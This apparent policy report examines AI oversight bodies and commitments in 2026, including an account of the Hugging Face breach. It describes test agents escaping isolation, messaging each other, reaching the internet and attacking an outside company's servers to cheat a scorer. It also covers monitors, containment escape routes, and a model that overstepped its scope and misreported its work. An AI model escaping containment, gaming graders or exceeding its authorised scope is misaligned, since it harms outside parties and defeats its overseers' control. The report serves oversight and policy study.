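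The two researchers found serious problems in three weeks, which is strong evidence that access is valuable. They had much less control over what happened to their findings. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

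In April, Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around all the relevant safeguards on GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. A promise not to release a model until the evaluator has retested the fix would address this directly.

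OpenAI announced the first full phase on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
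- Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo alone is sending six people for four months, or 24 person-months of work, compared with about one and a half for the summer pilot. The access includes some unreleased models, source code and training data, and OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

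OpenAI's assessors still have much less access than an employee does. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

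Under the publication rules, Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can describe how the redactions affect its report. Readers will therefore at least know where something is missing, unlike in the summer pilot.

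thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* calls the four organisations good choices but says the programme clearly falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce has only six weeks for its first assessment and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broader study than the one OpenAI agreed to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed went further and accused the company of abandoning the promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they know what an employee there can see, and published terms support their main complaint.

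None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. This may be the most important omission. Evaluators inside the company would be well placed to check, because they could see whether a training run stopped when the policy required it to, or whether a model reached users without review. They have no power to stop anything, but they could make it much harder for the company to hide that it had bypassed a board or broken a promise.

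### The successes that few people see

This record probably makes review bodies look worse than they are, because reporters cover resignations and lawsuits but have nothing to cover when a committee persuades managers to drop a bad idea. Most accounts of the few known successes come from the companies themselves.

Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, said in 2018 that the company had turned down significant sales on the advice of Aether, its internal AI ethics committee, and in other cases had limited what the customer could do with the technology. If so, an advisory body led the company to give up revenue. Microsoft did not name the customers or the amounts, so outsiders cannot check how much the decisions cost or whether the sales would otherwise have gone through. Reuters reported a similar case at Google, whose cloud business turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help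 decide whom to lend to, after internal reviewers worried about discrimination.

DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a "key role" in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, according to Schuett and colleagues. DeepMind says it consulted more than 30 outside experts about risks such as misuse in biology before it published the code and a free database of predictions in 2021. Scientists have used both widely. This is good evidence that internal review can improve a release without preventing it. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a committee and managers disagree, because there is no sign that they did in this case.

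*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, governments, universities and nonprofits. The researchers promised them anonymity to try to see more of this hidden work. Eight of them described a board that reviewed algorithms, and three of those boards had no power to make decisions. The boards in finance were stricter. They reviewed every model, scrutinized the riskier ones more closely, and approved models by consensus. Their members served as part of their jobs, whereas most of the other boards relied on volunteers.

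For four of the eight boards, the interviewees gave no measure of success, in two cases because the organisation had not yet chosen one. One of the finance boards used the absence of public failures, which could as easily result from luck as from good review. But a board in the health sector counted its approvals and the problems it caught before a system went into use. An AI company could publish the same figures for its safety committee, along with the number of times management overruled it, without describing any of its models.

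## What investigations of the 2026 incidents show

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI already had a published safety framework, an internal safety advisory group and a board committee that could hold back releases. None of these stopped the test that led to the breach. OpenAI and outside researchers have since published investigations showing where each safeguard might have worked but didn't.

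### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents, which use tools and work through many steps on their own, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment, but agents left one another messages on a shared internal service, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

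OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
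| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to the same test | OpenAI stopped the active runs and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

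The response to the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse. Staff already knew that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems, and the main attack began two weeks later. OpenAI stopped the tests and made repairs after the failure in early July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public the day after. This was quick, but by then Hugging Face had found the break-in on its own, and nine days had passed since agents first ran commands on its servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, found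 gaps in governance as well as monitoring.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

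Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the automatic scorer, which they expected to reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer did not check for cheating.

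The difference affects the remedy, because removing the impossible tasks might have removed the reason for the attack, which hiding the answers better would not have done. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published on the same day as both reports, also describes the agents' concern with the scorer, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact.

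OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The earlier episodes in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators state that, except where they note it, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied on AI agents to read much of the material, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

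The investigators acknowledge that they worried the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but this pressure is still a weakness of an arrangement in which the company being investigated decides whether to allow another investigation.

The scope matters even more for judging committees. It excluded the late-May warning, and OpenAI's technical report covers mainly technical lessons and leaves the company's response process to a separate review. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did but depends almost entirely on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew and decided. California's suit against OpenAI may eventually bring out more internal records.

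METR has argued that AI companies should log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post about the findings, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board. If companies won't agree to that, the commenter thought, legislators should consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity.

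### Technical and institutional causes

The technical causes of the Hugging Face breach are fairly clear. Many agents shared one service and the same login to it. The service could reach the internet, so a flaw in it gave the agents a way out. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning mostly when employees used the models for coding, not during research runs. Training had also rewarded some of the behaviour. In one run that contributed to the main model involved, agents probed the systems around them more often as training went on.

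The institutional causes appear mostly in the list of remedies. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to define which behaviours staff must escalate, name the teams that must take part, and clarify who may pause a run, isolate a system or notify affected parties. These promises suggest that the on-call staff in June had no clear rule requiring them to stop, but OpenAI doesn't say so directly, and the staff may have misread an existing rule.

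OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its detection methods after studying what had happened. Someone would also have had to stop the test in response to the alert, and nobody did so after the alert on 27 June.

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler technical cause. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude had "gained unauthorized access" to outside organisations during testing, CBS News reported. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, attributed this to misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. But at least three months passed between the earliest of these tests and the disclosure, which suggests that nobody was routinely checking whether test environments were closed,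 or that reports of a problem were passed on slowly.

In Australia the institutional problem was late notification. ITPro noted that the admissions following the Hugging Face breach included the hacking of an Australian government website. The government also received late notice about its Medicare portal. Better containment might have prevented the access, but it would not have sped up notification. The speed of notification depends on who inside a company decides that outsiders must be told about an incident, and on whether that person has a deadline.

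### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's technical remedies came first. The company cut research systems off from the internet more thoroughly, isolated riskier model code more strongly, and extended monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. It also stopped several kinds of work. Details of the August and September training pauses come partly from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

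| What OpenAI stopped | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The test behind the breach | From 20 July | Still off when OpenAI reported on 26 August |
| All training and use of the main model involved | From 25 July | No end date given |
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | No start date given |
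| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |

The main institutional remedy in the August plan was a set of time limits for raising and handling alerts. The monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If staff can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the work. This is close to a testable commitment, though OpenAI itself checks whether the limits are met.

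Within a month, on 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reported, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. That seems far longer than the August plan intended, unless OpenAI had not yet put the rule into effect or did not class the alert as serious enough. Because the plan gave a number of minutes, outsiders can at least see that the delay needs explaining.

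In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It doesn't rely on researchers' own code, and if Control Room fails, the models stop too. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described full safety cases as a goal.

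The 35 seconds start when a person or system gives the order to stop. OpenAI has not broken down the two and a half hours in September, so it's unclear how much of that time Control Room would have saved. If most of it was spent deciding what to do, Control Room would have saved very little. A commitment measured from the first detection to the last output would cover both the time people take to decide and the time the system takes to stop.

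The condition for ending the September pause was also vague. According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It added blocks in two independent layers before restarting. On 23 October, about three weeks after the restart, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described tests in which the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found problems including ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. These results are useful evidence, but outsiders did not have them when OpenAI decided it was confident enough.

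InfoCom reported that OpenAI later described the pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic said that its own six-week delay in November was unrelated to any incident.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September, during the training pause, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but Jain described a trade-off between laziness, where a model stops at every obstacle, and the risk that a model that never stops may do things it shouldn't.

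That is a recognisable standard, and it concerns the same kind of conduct as the Hugging Face breach, but Jain's statement included no test, score or pass mark. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms. He wanted independent oversight of such decisions, and Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules led by governments.

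Beaumont attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. No public account documents a role for the board's Safety and Security Committee or the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's committee oversees these decisions. The company may have followed that formal process, or the researchers may simply have persuaded the head of safety.

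The delay is good evidence that OpenAI can hold back a planned release for safety reasons, but it is poor evidence about which arrangement makes it do so. Outsiders would have learned much more if the announcement had included one sentence saying who recommended the delay and who approved it.

### OpenAI's account in November

On 18 November OpenAI set out its whole approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone. If the evidence of safety isn't good enough, it may stop training or cancel a release.

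The three stages correct an important weakness in the 2025 framework, which required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and in July OpenAI had not yet assigned the Critical level to any model. Weeks after the breach, OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

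Internal use remains worrying because employees can let a model work with the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems before the public has access. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and monitors all such use of its frontier models. Before this use begins, it also tests the models for attempts to get around restrictions.

The account is much more specific about technical measures than about review bodies. OpenAI commits to offline training and a 35-second stop. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞. The August technical report was no more specific about the two bodies, which it covered in a single paragraph at the end. Neither document names a decision that either body changed.

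The advisory group has one definite job, which is to settle disagreements about whether to publish an incident. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish one. This should help with slow disclosure, because a worried engineer no longer needs a manager's support to raise the matter. However, the group's members are company leaders, and OpenAI promises disclosure only where it is possible and appropriate. A deadline for notifying the owner of an affected system would leave them much less discretion.

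### What a committee or a commitment might have changed

The investigations show that people at OpenAI saw warnings, that a test continued after one of those warnings, and that repairs in early July failed to contain the agents. They can't show what would have happened under different rules, though some alternatives are more plausible than others.

The Safety and Security Committee's only known power was over releases, so it was badly placed to prevent the breach. A committee that also oversaw internal testing could have acted in time if it had heard about the late-May episode, because the main attack came more than six weeks later, and even a committee that met monthly would have met in between. But the warning did not reach the leaders responsible for responding to incidents, and there is little reason to think it would have reached part-time directors. The committee could have helped most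 by insisting earlier on a rule that such reports go to someone with the authority to stop a test.

A specific commitment looks better suited to the events of 27 June. If OpenAI had promised to stop any test in which isolated agents communicated with one another or reached the internet without permission, the rule would have applied that day, because the on-call staff had already found the message board. They would not have needed to judge how serious the activity was.

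Stopping would probably not have been enough. In July OpenAI stopped, closed the flaws it had found and restarted two days later, but agents then escaped through a different flaw that nobody knew about. The illustrative promise earlier in this report might also have failed, because the outside evaluator it requires could have truthfully confirmed that the old route was closed while another remained open. It would be better to restart only after strong models have spent a fixed amount of time trying to escape the repaired environment and failed. OpenAI described similar testing in October. Someone other than the team waiting for the results should decide whether the testing was thorough enough.

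A committee would have been a clumsy safeguard against Anthropic's misconfigured tests, since directors don't inspect network settings. An automatic check could try to reach an outside address before each test and cancel the test if it connected. This would catch many simple mistakes with very little effort, though not flaws that only a capable agent could find. A committee could have been more useful after the first discovery, by asking how many other tests had the same fault and setting a deadline for the answer.

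Late notification, as in the Medicare case, is the easiest failure to cover with a written promise. A company could commit to notifying a system's owner within 24 hours of learning that its models had entered it. But OpenAI would have met that deadline with Hugging Face, because it didn't know its agents were responsible until 20 July. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI first asked whether its own data was safe. A company would therefore also need to promise to search its logs promptly when another organisation reports a break-in that its models could have caused.

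## What public commissions and panels have produced

After the break-ins of summer 2026, several American scholars and politicians proposed new public bodies to deal with AI. Some would study the problem and advise, one would make and enforce rules, and others would be committees of Congress. Earlier bodies have done similar work on AI and on national security, and their records show how often that work led to an enforceable duty.

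### Proposals for a commission, a regulator and a committee

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, who advised the US commerce secretary on technology under Joe Biden, called for a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest representatives and independent experts. The commission would have six months to make its first report. It would set out what the government can already do about AI risks and what it still needs to build, what developers owe the public and how to enforce that, how information about dangers should reach officials, and which agreements to seek with other countries, including China.

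Baird says Congress should require embedded independent reviewers and government safety review right away, while the commission works on permanent rules. If Congress did both, the commission would be unlikely to displace definite commitments. But Congress could easily create only the commission, because it would place almost no burden on AI companies, while compulsory reviewers would place a considerable one.

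A regulator would have far more power. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Cass Sunstein (2026), a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under Barack Obama, proposed an agency, ideally with five members. It could investigate companies, demand regular reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Despite its name, it would be a permanent agency, unlike the kind of commission Baird wants. Sunstein suggests that it report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, and he leaves open whether companies should need a licence from it.

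Sunstein would like the agency to be independent but doubts that it could be, because recent Supreme Court decisions leave little room for agencies whose members the president can't dismiss at will. As a fallback, he suggests that the president publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause. Anyone could see whether the president had kept that promise, but Sunstein admits that no court could enforce it.

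There is already an example of what worries him. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have backed a bill for a permanent AI safety board in the same department, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. Such a board might face the same pressure. A state body would be further from the White House, and a proposed California ballot measure would let a commission fine AI companies up to 20 percent of their California revenue for certain violations, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

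The proposal that got the most attention in Washington was for a Senate select committee on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado made it on 19 November in a letter to the two Democrats competing to lead the Senate's incoming majority (Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked that the committee have the power and resources to help the Senate keep up with the technology. He also asked for third-party evaluation of models, clear rules to hold companies accountable, and consideration of a ban on recursive self-improvement.

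Chris Van Hollen, the challenger in that contest, supported the idea but preferred a joint committee of both chambers. His plan would also require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make them legally liable for the risks they create, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. He promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", WFTV reported. Senators Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, both in line to lead important committees, did not commit themselves.

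Van Hollen partly answered Cruz by saying that the joint committee would complement existing committees and leave legislation to them. This limit would make the joint committee easier to accept but much weaker. It could hold hearings and keep attention on the subject, but another committee would still have to write and approve any bill.

### Where Congress stood in early December

Chuck Schumer defeated Van Hollen for Senate majority leader on 1 December, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*. Unnamed people quoted in WPXI's *The Latest* put the vote at 38 to 12. Before the vote, Schumer's spokeswoman said he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming heads of the existing committees.

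Three days after the vote, senators had not decided whether to create a new committee, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers also had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, and Baird's commission and Sunstein's regulator were still proposals. Bills and drafts already contained several more specific ideas, including federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", meaning a reliable way to shut a model down. If Congress forms a committee next year, what happens to these ideas will show whether the committee helped or displaced them.

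A committee is much easier to create than a legal duty. The Senate can set up a select committee by a resolution, which doesn't go to the president. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a law needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and, if the president vetoes it, 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him. Democrats will have 56 senators, and Donald Trump has resisted binding rules. A senator who sincerely wants strict rules might start with a committee because the votes allow it.

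### Two earlier federal bodies

In 2023 Schumer and three other senators formed a bipartisan working group on AI, which held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and others. The group published a roadmap in May 2024, about a year after it began work.

The roadmap's most definite recommendation was a funding target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, as IBTimes UK reported. WFTV misreports this as at least $32 billion over three years. On most other subjects, the four senators encouraged committees to consider legislation, which left the hard choices to others. In 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, a subject the roadmap had mentioned. It passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, and Hickenlooper said in November that "there's a perception that we haven't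 done anything."

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the secrecy. They argue that without public hearings, neither the press nor voters understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act. In June 2023, before anyone knew how the work would end, they had already objected to the private meetings. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

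The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is a counterexample to the argument about secrecy. Congress created it in August 2018 to advise on AI and national security, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commission met in private until a federal judge ruled in 2020 that it had to follow the law on open meetings. Congress still acted on several of its recommendations, some before the final report appeared in March 2021.

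Its methods help explain this. The commission issued recommendations in instalments and drafted legislative text that members of Congress could copy. It also aimed to get its proposals into the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. The bill that became law in January 2021, for instance, set up a task force to plan a shared national computing resource for AI researchers, an idea the commission had supported.

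The commission mostly asked Congress to spend money, create offices and train people, which companies had little reason to oppose. Its success is therefore weak evidence that Congress would accept a panel's advice to make developers pause or submit to audits. Even some of its requests for money went unmet. The commission called for $32 billion a year, and three years later the Senate's roadmap still listed that figure as a goal.

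### California's two panels

California offers a better test because its panels dealt directly with the safety of frontier models. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have placed several specific duties on developers. He formed a group of academics at the same time, CalMatters reported. This case fits the first section's test for displacement very closely, because the governor rejected specific commitments and set up a panel in their place.

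The group published draft recommendations in March 2025. It asked lawmakers to require companies to disclose risks, have an independent third party evaluate models, protect whistleblowers, and consider a system for telling the government about harmful models, according to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out that June, almost nine months after the veto. It proposed no specific legislation, as the law firm Farella Braun + Martel noted in *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*.

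Wiener turned much of this advice into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report certain dangers. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations with a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. To satisfy opponents, lawmakers then removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a later Assembly analysis. The panel had supported outside evaluation, so this weakening came from the legislature and the bill's opponents.

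Newsom returned to the subject after the incidents of summer 2026. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, told a state agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November. It set four questions about possible changes to the law:

- whether to place independent verifiers inside the laboratories
- whether to have outsiders verify the safety documents that companies already file
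- whether to require a kill switch and check regularly that it works
- whether to widen the definition of a reportable incident to include loss of control over a model

Five days later, Newsom named Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as the experts (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

The state published the report on 18 November, two months after the order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its proposals. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the order had not specifically asked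 about.

| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Within 48 hours |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | Required at every stage |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | None | Developers must show they can; the state can order it |
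| AI systems doing AI research | No limit | No limit | The state can impose a cap |

The table gives some support to the fear of displacement. Newsom rejected a shutdown requirement in 2024, and his order revived the idea two years later (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). California had no such rule during the incidents of 2026. However, the veto stopped the bill, and Newsom might have vetoed it without appointing a panel. The panel may even have saved the disclosure and whistleblower duties by giving Newsom a respectable reason to sign them after he had just rejected them.

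The 2026 group was faster and more specific than its predecessor, partly because the order asked narrow questions and partly because the group could build on the earlier panel's work and a year of SB 53. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals, such as making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the cap on self-improvement would also work through computing power, by limiting how much of it a company could use to have AI systems do AI research. The proposal would create a power to set a cap, but neither account gives a number. By the five-part test, the proposal has a measurement, an action and a checker, but no threshold yet.

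Membership probably matters too. Hadfield had argued for years that governments should license private organisations to regulate AI, and the report recommends licensed auditors. That may mean only that the state chose someone who knew the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the 2025 group's leaders, is now chief global affairs officer at Anthropic and welcomed the new report on the company's behalf. He also co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a 13-author study of how California is implementing SB 53. None of this shows bias, but there are few experts, and the same people can end up advising governments and working for the companies those governments regulate.

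None of the November proposals had become law by early December. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The legislature was due back on 7 December, leaving it little more than two weeks to act. The proposals could survive a missed deadline, because Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put full incident reporting and shutdown authority into law.

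### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They assess evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and summarise it once a year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It would be unfair to judge the panel by how many laws it produces, because its terms require it to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

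The panel could still help with testable commitments. Governments can't agree on a threshold if they disagree about what a model can do, and a shared account of the evidence might settle some of those disagreements. The closest precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments established it in 1988, it issued its first assessment in 1990, and they signed a climate convention in 1992. Binding limits on rich countries' emissions followed in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, nine years after the panel began. Progress in AI would leave a yearly report out of date much sooner than a climate assessment.

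### Whether commissions change policy

Amy Zegart, an American political scientist, argued in 2004 that presidents use commissions for at least three purposes, and that the common view of commissions as a way to avoid decisions is too simple. Some commissions build public support for what the president already wants to do, and some supply facts and ideas. Others bring rival groups together to find a compromise, and these can succeed without producing new facts. In these terms, the UN panel supplies information, while Baird's commission would mostly look for a compromise, since she wants legislators and AI developers among its members.

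In a 2011 book, Jordan Tama, another political scientist, examined about fifty American commissions on national security. He found that commissions were more likely to change policy when a crisis prompted their creation or when they had a narrow mandate. He attributes their influence to political credibility. When respected members of both parties agree on a recommendation, legislators can support it without seeming to give in to the other side.

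Tama's findings favour setting up a commission on AI now, while the summer's incidents are still fresh, and favour the narrow questions in Newsom's order over Baird's four very broad ones. But a crisis can produce reform without a commission, so it is hard to tell how much of the change a commission caused. The best evidence of its influence would be recommendations that nobody was promoting before the commission made them.

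In a 2017 report for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Emma Norris and Marcus Shepheard counted 68 British public inquiries since 1990. Parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of them to see what the government had done. An inquiry usually closes once it publishes its report, and nobody is then responsible for following up on its recommendations. Norris and Shepheard proposed that the government report its progress to Parliament every year.

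An inquiry can also produce exact and lasting rules. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in July 1988, the Scottish judge Lord Cullen led an inquiry that reported in November 1990. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. Regulations that took effect in May 1993 required operators of offshore installations to submit a safety case for approval by a regulator. OpenAI now requires the same kind of document for some research, but it approves its own. Cullen's inquiry could study a disaster that had already happened, question a known industry and hand its work to a regulator, whereas an AI commission would have to imagine some of the disasters it wanted to prevent.

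### Baird's two precedents

Baird cites the Aspin-Brown Commission and the 9/11 Commission as evidence that a commission can build agreement quickly, but their histories support this claim less than she suggests.

Congress set up the Aspin-Brown Commission in October 1994, almost five years after the Berlin Wall fell, to consider the future of the intelligence agencies. It reported in March 1996. Baird credits it with proposing a shift towards threats such as international terrorism years before most Americans understood them. That was good judgement, but Congress and the agencies did little with most of the advice. Congress added some senior management posts in 1996 but left the director of central intelligence with weak control over the other agencies' money and staff. The 9/11 Commission found the same weakness eight years later.

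In a 2005 study, Zegart measured this neglect across 12 unclassified reports on intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before the September 2001 attacks, including Aspin-Brown's. The reports made 340 recommendations for improving intelligence. By the day before the attacks, the government had fully carried out 35 of them (about 10 percent) and done nothing about 268 (79 percent). The reports had correctly identified many of the problems, which suggests that knowing what to do was not the main obstacle.

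The 9/11 Commission did much better. Congress created it in November 2002, more than a year after the attacks, and it reported in July 2004. Its five Republicans and five Democrats agreed on all 41 recommendations. Five months after the report, Congress passed a law that created a director of national intelligence and established a national counterterrorism centre in statute. A second law followed in 2007.

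Baird says a task force she led at the Markle Foundation gave the commission a head start by producing a plan for sharing information in its first six months. If so, six months is realistic for a useful first report, but much less so for a law, since the first major law came more than three years after the attacks.

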